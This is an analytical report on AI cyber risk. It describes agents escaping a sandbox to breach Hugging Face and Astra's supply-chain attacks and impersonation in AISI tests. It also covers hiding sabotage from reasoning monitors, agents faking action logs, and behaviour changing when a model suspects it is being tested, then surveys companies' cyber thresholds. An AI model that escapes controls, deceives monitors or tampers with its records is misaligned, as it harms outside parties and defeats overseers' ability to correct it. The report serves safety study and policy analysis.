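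The attack's role in the pause is a little unclear. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the attack, might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, though, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the incident to harden its training systems. The attack and the evidence about Astra probably both contributed. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

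### Testing whether models stay within bounds

OpenAI turned the incident into a test by adding a decoy, or honeypot, to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The decoy was a second copy of the flag, placed in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the forbidden infrastructure in 56% of trials. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of trials.

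OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes other tests of the same kind, including one by AISI. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could do no real harm. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people build on. In some runs, Astra invented identities, made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to gain its developers' trust, then tried to slip in malicious code.

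| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking the planted targets | 56% | 0% |
| Automatic reviewer | Retrying or getting round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings at work | Looking for a way round a restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Planted message board | Following other agents' improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| AISI, rules silent on internet access | Malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks | Not given | 12% (60 of 499) |
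| AISI, rules more clearly against internet access | The same | Not given | 0.4% (2 of 500) |

The same model left every honeypot alone but attacked outsiders in 12% of AISI's challenges. The wording of the rules explains part of the difference, since a clearer ban on internet access cut the attack rate by a factor of 30. OpenAI likewise found that its coding agents mostly misbehave because they push too hard to finish a task and treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

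But the honeypot test also relied on an unwritten rule, so that can't be the full explanation. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and breaking into a honeypot to grab the flag is a direct way to cheat. Winning a stranger's trust in order to corrupt their software is a less familiar kind of misconduct, and what Astra learned about cheating may not fully carry over to it. If so, the zero on the honeypot test applies only to a narrow kind of temptation. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

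Astra might also behave differently when it suspects a test. In AISI's challenges it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the 12% is less worrying. AISI hasn't settled this, but it notes that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment fake before doing something out of bounds. Suspecting a test could also make Astra look safer than it is. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence in either direction.

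OpenAI also tested Astra's behaviour in ordinary work by replaying 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks in a simulation. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor judged misbehaviour from each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Astra's lower count may therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

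Astra is probably much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect, but low rates still matter when a company runs models in large numbers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.4% chance of attacking an outsider, about 40 would. A single agent can also be enough to cause harm if it shares what it finds, as the one that posted the Hugging Face credentials did.

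### Whether bad test design explains it

One objection is that these were engineering failures. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that people chose the goal, the test, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. Cases at other companies seem to fit this explanation. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Forkast attributes these to the testing infrastructure rather than the models. A model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

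OpenAI's own findings support much of this. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. CSIS also criticises the company for patching the immediate flaws in early July and carrying on. Better engineering would very likely have prevented this attack.

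The models may still have been part of the problem. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. After OpenAI closed the first routes, the agents needed about a day to find another. In the honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra faced the same temptation under the same conditions, with very different results, so a model's own tendencies clearly matter.

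Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid. The first attempted break-in came from an agent that had a spreadsheet but was missing some files, and customers will give agents tasks like that every day. A weaker model would have got stuck, and the same mistakes in test design would probably have done OpenAI very little harm. As models get better at hacking, the same mistake can do more damage, so developers have to make fewer mistakes. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough.

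### Why hacking skill makes other risks worse

A developer's safeguards against a model's other dangerous abilities work only while the developer controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. Better AI hacking makes such theft easier, so it raises the risk of biological misuse even if the model's knowledge of biology hasn't improved.

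An outsider could use an AI model to break in and steal weights, or the model itself could copy them out from inside the company. The July attack is evidence that the second route is plausible, because the agents that took over OpenAI's research machines also reached credentials for its cloud systems. OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights, but the company has since tightened access to them and now encrypts the saved copies of Astra.

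OpenAI has also tested behavior closer to theft. In a replica of its own systems, it gave models an ordinary coding task and told them to secretly carry out a second one, such as transferring protected weights or switching off monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding the second task from a monitor that read only its reasoning. A monitor built for the test, which also saw every action, caught nearly all the attempts. But Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising the top-level alert that calls in the security team. The experiment tested Astra's ability to carry out sabotage, but because OpenAI ordered it, the results don't show whether Astra would attempt it without being told to.

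Hacking skill can also undermine safety tests. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it examined showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to fake some entries. The fakes it found were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But developers rely on similar records when they test for other severe risks, and a reassuring result is less reliable if the model can rewrite the records behind it.

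### Doubts inside the companies

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, sell only narrower products, or stop training stronger models altogether.

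OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. It also gives outsiders no way to check what the unreleased models can do. The concern about containment is still credible because it matches what OpenAI published about the July incident. Anthropic's reply is also right about that case. A ban on releases would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage.

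## What the thresholds say

A company decides whether a model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards by comparing the model with a written threshold. Most cyber thresholds are only a sentence or two long, so small differences in wording matter a lot. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in web browsers but can't get through a closely watched corporate network would be Critical on Microsoft's scale but probably only High on OpenAI's.

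### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four things that a threshold can measure: training compute, capability, outcomes and risk.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute. But training compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. Two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in hacking ability if only one was trained on cyber tasks, as GLM-5.3 was. Training compute also excludes the tokens a model uses during an attack, and the number of tokens made a large difference on AISI's cyber ranges.

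A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as writing a working exploit for an unknown flaw. It tracks danger better than a threshold based on computing power, and testers can check an ability more easily than they can estimate harm. But they have to choose tests that resemble what attackers do, because a model that solves every hacking puzzle may still fail against a company that defends itself.

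An outcome threshold is defined by a harmful event, such as the takeover of a well-protected company's network, and by how much the model would help bring it about. This ties the threshold to real damage, but the developer has to think of the events in advance. The Forum's list of Meta's three cyber outcomes includes corporate networks, zero-days and fraud, but not industrial equipment.

A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself. A company might refuse to accept more than a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to an attack costing a billion dollars. This kind of threshold is closest to what people care about, but the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose a company calculates expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. If each of these four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three,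 the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Even if the errors partly cancel out, it could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same model is within the limit.

The Forum suggests combining the approaches. A developer could use training compute to decide which models to examine, then compare each one with an older reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed much. The categories also overlap. The Forum classes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, but its wording refers to expected harm, so applying it requires at least a rough estimate of risk.

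### Uplift and autonomous attack

The companies' cyber thresholds often concern whether a model can help people with limited skills carry out attacks or can carry out an attack by itself.

A simple way to measure uplift is

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose 10,000 unskilled people each try to break into a company, and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. That would mean 90 more break-ins. If the same model raises the chance for 20 expert teams from 30% to 60%, that would mean six more. The novices account for most of the extra break-ins, even though each expert team gets far more uplift than each novice. The six extra break-ins by experts could still do more damage.

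Most thresholds concern novices. The Forum observes that companies generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups in their frameworks, though these groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Such groups may gain less from a model because they already have the skills. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for many people with a lot of help for one dangerous attacker.

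An autonomous attack is one that a model plans and carries out from beginning to end without human direction. The Forum says its members generally agree that the ability to do this calls for extra safeguards. An agent can work around the clock and attack many targets at once, so the number of available experts no longer limits the number of attacks.

As agents improve, the two ideas increasingly describe the same models. If an agent can carry out a whole attack, an unskilled person only has to ask for one. The two ideas still differ when an agent attacks without being asked, because it gives nobody uplift.

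The companies address that danger in different parts of their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes it partly under cybersecurity. One risk it lists beside the High level is that a model able to work alone for long periods could get past sandboxes and monitoring, leaving OpenAI unable to track other risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a separate threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A company that applies its cyber threshold correctly may therefore still need other parts of its framework to address the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack.

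### The companies' wording

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google's from April 2026. Both match the table of thresholds that the Forum compiled in January 2026. The wording for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon comes from that table.

| Company | Level | What the model can do, or what happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically |
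| OpenAI | Critical | Without human intervention, builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automatically takes over a corporate-scale network protected by best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login |
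| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them" |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams on a large scale |
| Microsoft | Low | Can gather public information about security threats, but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Microsoft | Medium | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or impersonation by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets |
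| Microsoft | High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a person of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days |
| Microsoft | Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities", or lets well-funded experts use "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" |
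| Amazon | One level | Gives "material uplift", beyond other public research or tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |

Of OpenAI's two levels, High is meant for models that make familiar kinds of attack significantly more dangerous, and Critical is meant for models that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" only for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

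OpenAI restates these levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Tier 1 covers technical help with known methods and help equivalent to what the public can already find. Tier 2 resembles High but specifies that the uplift goes to small organisations. Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but none of the cyber tiers contains a number, so someone still has to decide which test results cross a threshold.

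A model might meet the wording of Critical, Microsoft's top level, before it clearly met that of High, the level below. High requires help with disruptive or destructive attacks, but a model can reach Critical just by helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, which someone could do without destroying anything.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones. It assesses models at intervals, so a model could cross a main threshold between two assessments. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google knows that the model may soon cross the main one.

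How much lower the alert threshold has to be depends on how fast models improve. If ability doubles every D months and the company needs T months of warning, it should set the alert at or below

A = C × 2^(−T/D)

where C is the main threshold. Suppose the main threshold corresponded to hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and the company needed six months of warning. It would have to set the alert at about 12 hours if ability doubled every eight months, and at about seven hours if it doubled every four. The numbers are invented, because Google defines its cyber threshold in words and publishes no figure for the alert in its framework. Google does say it may adjust its alert thresholds if fast progress makes the safety margin too small. At the pace of 2026, an alert only "marginally earlier" than the main threshold, as Google describes it, would probably come too late.

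In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and misalignment, but not cyberattacks. A model could therefore help criminals cause a lot of moderate damage and still stay below every cyber threshold in Google's framework.

### Anthropic's missing threshold

The Forum's table also lists the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a cyber threshold for Anthropic. The description comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which put this ability on a list of those needing "ongoing assessment", separate from its formal thresholds.

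Anthropic set no threshold because it didn't yet know where one should be or which safeguards a model that crossed it would need. It also thought that, by the time models reached that level, their value to defenders might have made stronger safeguards unnecessary. The company planned to use its assessments to settle the question in a future version of the policy.

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, and the policy's list of changes gives no specific reason for leaving them out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that the company's report also has no chapter or formal rating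 for cyber.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains how the company prioritizes threats in general. Anthropic thinks it can develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few threats. It looks for threats that are likely, could do great damage, and to which AI clearly contributes. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI is likely to change that pattern. It pays extra attention to threats that give little early warning.

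Cyberattacks easily meet the condition about AI's contribution. But they have rarely killed many people, and defenders often notice when attacks increase, as several government agencies did in autumn 2026. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of ransomware could cost billions without causing harm anywhere near that scale. These considerations may explain the omission, but Anthropic doesn't apply them to cyber when it explains its criteria in the report.

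Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although its policy had no threshold that required this. When it later launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but the policy does not include that threshold.

A company that relies on judgement can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the policy, and Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview is good evidence that relying on judgement can work. But outsiders can't tell which future models should get the same treatment. Anthropic could release a model with stronger hacking ability without crossing any cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

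### What the important words mean

Companies that do have thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide for themselves what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 6% to 9%. The attacker now succeeds 50% more often, but the chance of success has risen by only three percentage points. Someone worried about thousands of attackers would probably look at the relative increase, while someone thinking of a single attacker might look at the absolute one. None of the wordings in the table specifies which to use.

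"Hardened" is just as flexible. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, but its thresholds don't explain how the two differ. Meta is more specific, giving full patching and multi-factor login as examples of best practice. Neither example involves a person watching the network, which can sharply reduce an agent's chance of success. In the earlier calculation of a 32-step attack, that chance fell from 72% to 16% when a security team caught the agent after half of its failed attempts. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, depending on whether it thinks a hardened network includes a security team.

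OpenAI's Critical level also requires exploits in "many" critical systems, which could mean a certain number of products or a large share of the important ones. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which most people would call many systems. But finding a flaw is easier than building an exploit, and a browser may not be a "critical system" in the same sense as the software that runs a power station.

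"Novel" has at least two meanings in these thresholds. Microsoft mentions "novel zero-day exploit chains", where the flaws are new but the attack may otherwise be ordinary. OpenAI's Critical level refers to novel strategies, so the plan has to be new. OpenAI considers new flaws and new ways of controlling hacked machines especially serious because they are scarce and hard to predict.

A strict reading of "novel" would exclude most known AI-assisted attacks. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the attacks of autumn 2026 as faster and cheaper but not novel. This fits OpenAI's thresholds, which place an increase in existing threats at High and new kinds of threat at Critical. Still, enough ordinary attacks at once could do as much damage as a novel one.

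"Without human intervention" is hard to apply to real operations, although it seems clearer. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did most of the work but people stepped in at a few points, so on a literal reading the campaign wasn't autonomous. But if those people mostly approved what Claude proposed, it still needed very little human work. If an operation that used to take 1,000 hours of skilled labour now takes ten, the same team can run 100 times as many, even though none is fully autonomous. Hours of human work per attack would probably be a better measure than whether a person was involved at all.

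OpenAI's Critical level refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so a model can qualify even if people built the tools and scaffolding it uses.

### Uplift compared with what

The amount of uplift depends on what the attacker could have used instead. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Amazon's is other publicly available research and tools. OpenAI compares biological assistance with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds name no baseline and refer only to "existing bottlenecks". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) examines real attackers, and uses uplift to mean how much more harm they caused with AI than without it. It looks at how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of their operations.

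Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI, 40% with a model that anyone can download, and 45% with a company's new model. The new model adds 40 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 5 compared with what is already public. The company might reasonably call the first increase severe and the second minor.

When a threshold's baseline moves with public technology, the total danger can rise without any company crossing the threshold. If eight successive models each add five points to the one before, the total rises by 40 points, yet every developer can say that its own contribution was small. The problem is already real, since attackers can download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If such models count as publicly available tools, Amazon's next model could cross Amazon's threshold only if it were noticeably better at hacking than they are.

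A fixed baseline, on the other hand, may force a developer to heavily restrict a model no more dangerous than one anybody can run at home. These restrictions would inconvenience honest customers and do little to stop criminals. Google tries to avoid both problems by using a fixed baseline for the threshold and considering comparable public models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems better than a moving baseline, because the company at least has to acknowledge that its model is dangerous before arguing that public models are just as dangerous.

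### One imagined model

Suppose a developer has a model that can find an unknown flaw in any major web browser and write a working exploit within a day, without help. It succeeds nine times out of ten, and its exploits can take control of a visitor's computer. With other kinds of software, the model is no better than existing tools.

The developer also tests it on a simulated corporate network with up-to-date machines and a round-the-clock security team. The model sometimes gets in, but the team always notices and removes it before it reaches its goal.

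| Threshold | Does the model cross it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Yes | Automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws is enough |
| OpenAI Critical | Probably not | It exploits only browsers and loses against the defended network |
| Google Cyber uplift level 1 | Probably | Skilled attackers could do severe harm with its exploits, but someone has to estimate how much |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Probably not | It can't take over the defended network |
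| Meta Cyber 2 | Yes, if it is faster than the browser makers | The flaws have to remain unpatched when it exploits them |
| Meta Cyber 3 | No | It has shown no ability to run large-scale fraud |
| Microsoft High | Probably | It supplies an important part of a destructive attack |
| Microsoft Critical | Yes | A low-skilled person can use it to exploit major vulnerabilities |
| Amazon | Yes, unless public tools are as good | It finds valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation |
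| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold to cross | The policy contains none |

OpenAI's High level is easy to apply because a model can meet it either by carrying out a whole operation or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. The Critical level is more debatable. The more natural reading is that it requires exploits in several different kinds of software, but someone could argue that all the major browsers together amount to many critical systems, since browsers are hardened and enormous numbers of people depend on them.

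Careful readers could still disagree about which of OpenAI's legal tiers the imagined model belongs in. It matches the description of Tier 2, which corresponds to High, but not the examples beside that description in OpenAI's framework. The examples describe a model that can also run stealthy or aggressive campaigns and consistently avoid discovery or increase the damage, which the imagined model can't do.

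Even though the model couldn't finish the network attack alone, it may still greatly help a skilled attacker. A criminal gang may already know how to move through a network and avoid a security team, and need only the exploit. In the six-stage example from the beginning of the report, improving just that stage raised the gang's chance of success from 6% to 53%. This potential help to skilled attackers is the main reason to think the model crosses Google's threshold.

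Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean a higher chance of severe events or an increase in expected harm that is itself severe. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%. The attack would be severe by almost anyone's standard, but expected damage rises by only $500 million a year. Google attaches no figure to "severe", so it's unclear whether this increase would meet the threshold.

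Whether a model crosses Meta's Cyber 2 threshold depends on the defenders as well as the model. If browser makers have the same model and search their code first, there may be few flaws left for an attacker to find. An unchanged model could therefore cross the threshold in April and fall below it in December. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but it means Meta can't apply the threshold by testing the model alone.

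A different test could also reverse the result for Meta's Cyber 1 threshold. If the developer removed the security team but kept the patching and multi-factor login, the model might succeed, and the network would still match Meta's examples of best practice.

A model with the opposite strengths couldn't find new flaws but could use stolen passwords and known weaknesses to get through well-defended networks without help. It would cross OpenAI's High level and perhaps Meta's Cyber 1. It would not cross Amazon's threshold, which requires new vulnerabilities, and it would cross OpenAI's Critical level only if its strategies were novel. Yet it might be more useful than the first model to an ordinary ransomware gang, which can buy passwords and rarely needs a zero-day. The Forum notes that nearly every company treats zero-day discovery as a major warning sign. They are right to, but they could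 underestimate models that are very good at ordinary intrusion.

### Legal definitions

Laws now add their own definitions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Training compute helps determine which models these laws cover, and developers are then expected to consider particular kinds of harm.

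Cyber offence is one of these under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's framework describes it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. A model might create this risk by making attacks much easier for malicious people or by greatly increasing their impact. OpenAI's examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, so the imagined browser-hacking model clearly belongs in this category. The description specifies which risk a developer should assess, but it gives no death toll or amount of damage. The developer defines the tiers.

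California's Senate Bill 53 sets its thresholds at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. These are much lower than the thresholds in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the Forum cites as a precedent for catastrophic cyberattacks, caused damage usually estimated at about $10 billion. That is ten times California's figure, though lawyers could argue about how much of it was property damage. It is also far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.

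California's definition also requires the damage to come from a "single incident", so it fits a rare, enormous attack better than the steady growth in ordinary crime that OpenAI's High level is partly meant to catch. Suppose criminals use a model for 1,000 separate ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each. The total damage is $2 billion, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. If a self-spreading program caused the same total damage through one flaw in a widely used browser, it would probably count as one incident.

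The legal definitions also cover unauthorised model actions. OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as extortion or theft, if a person did it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this category well, because they got past OpenAI's controls and took passwords and private code. The known damage was far below California's figures, but the law covers the risk of such harm, even before anyone has suffered it.

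Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't exempt it from these laws, so it must consider cyberattacks where the law requires it, even if it leaves them off its own list of priorities. It addresses the Californian definition in separate compliance documents, and it assessed its model Claude Mythos 5.1 under both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework.

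## How a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. Between the two announcements, OpenAI ran more tests but did not change the wording of the threshold.

No test directly measures whether a model has crossed a threshold worded as broadly as "many hardened real-world critical systems". A company has to test something narrower, such as whether the model can exploit 41 known flaws in one part of a browser, and then use the score to argue that the model has or has not crossed the threshold.

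### From test results to a verdict

A company starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would need and how the attack would unfold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the worst outcomes and using past attacks to identify them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a concrete example. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven stages. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might take over. If stage i costs cᵢ and AI takes over a share sᵢ of it, the attackers save

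c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₇s₇

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and $600,000 of that is spent developing the exploit. A model that does 80% of the work in that stage, and none in the others, saves the attackers $480,000. Doing 80% of the work in a $20,000 stage would save them only $16,000. The threat model therefore helps Google decide which test results matter. Someone still has to estimate how many more attacks would happen at the lower cost.

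The company runs automated tests next, because it can easily repeat them on every version of a model. Testers try to find the most the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They usually switch off safeguards, supply tools and allow many attempts. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, and about 87% of the time with 200.

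Counting the best attempt makes sense for work that an attacker can repeat in private, such as searching a program for flaws. It overstates a model's ability to attack a closely watched network, where one failure may alert the defenders. Elicitation can also fall short of what attackers achieve. Slater, an executive at a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, reports in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Attackers could do similar work on an open-weight model.

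Experts then try the model on real software in a laboratory, and outside evaluators run their own tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows much the same order for cybersecurity, with separate sections on threat models, the comparison with the critical level, elicitation, outside testing and conclusions.

Finally, people inside the company decide what the evidence means. At Google, cybersecurity experts review the results and judge whether the model has reached the critical level. At OpenAI, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Outsiders can influence these decisions through their test results.

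Readers can't easily tell from the published scores what result would have changed a verdict. For some of its biology tests, OpenAI publishes an "indicative threshold", a score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. It based one of these thresholds on a simple statistical baseline, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Its account of Astra's cyber tests includes no such thresholds.

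The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he describes the company's threshold decisions this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks most of the decisions turn out well, but he wants Anthropic to specify what result would have triggered its next biology threshold. That seems a reasonable request for cyber thresholds too, because a company that announces a fixed pass mark in advance can't quietly raise it after seeing the score, although the mark can go out of date when models saturate the test.

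### Has reached, cannot rule out, treated as

When a company says a model "has reached" a threshold, it has found that the model has the ability the threshold describes. "Cannot rule out" means the company doesn't have good enough evidence that the model lacks that ability. "Treated as" means the company has decided to apply a level's safeguards, whether or not it has found that the model reached that level.

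A company can sensibly treat a model as dangerous even if it thinks the model probably isn't. Suppose it puts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at q. Unnecessary safeguards would cost F, and a dangerous model without safeguards would cost M. Applying the safeguards is the cheaper choice on average when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should apply the safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. A precautionary rating follows this reasoning, though no company publishes such a calculation for cyber risk.

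OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity was precautionary. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as the first launch it was treating as High for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

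OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more strongly when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He presented a precaution as a finding, so people who saw only the post would have thought OpenAI was more certain than it was.

Irregular's results left much doubt about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model did well on narrow tasks such as explaining vulnerabilities but completed none of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular described High as a conservative posture that "canary thresholds" (early signs of danger in test results) may trigger. The failures don't prove that the model was below High, because a model can also reach that level by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically, but they make Altman's wording hard to justify.

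Whether a company can rule out a dangerous ability also depends on the quality of its tests. If its hardest test is too easy, the company may be unable to rule out the ability in a model that lacks it, even though a harder test could. So although OpenAI began applying its High safeguards for cyber in February 2026, that date is a poor guide to when its models gained the ability.

Further testing can reverse a precautionary rating. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not. Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into such decisions to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models.

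### Gemini 3 Pro and the alert threshold

In November 2025, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level. It used two sets of challenges that it had developed with an outside company.

The first set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each tests one task that might slow an attacker down, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut the testers had not intended. Google's experts read the records and decided that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, so they counted them. Counting them was the cautious choice, since leaving them out would have lowered the score to nine.

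The second set has 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, so Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. This failure is fairly strong evidence about what the model could do at the time. If it had a 3% chance of finishing a given challenge, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

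The zero is weaker evidence of how far the model was from the critical level, because failing a single stage is enough to produce a zero. Counting the stages completed in each challenge would have given a better warning.

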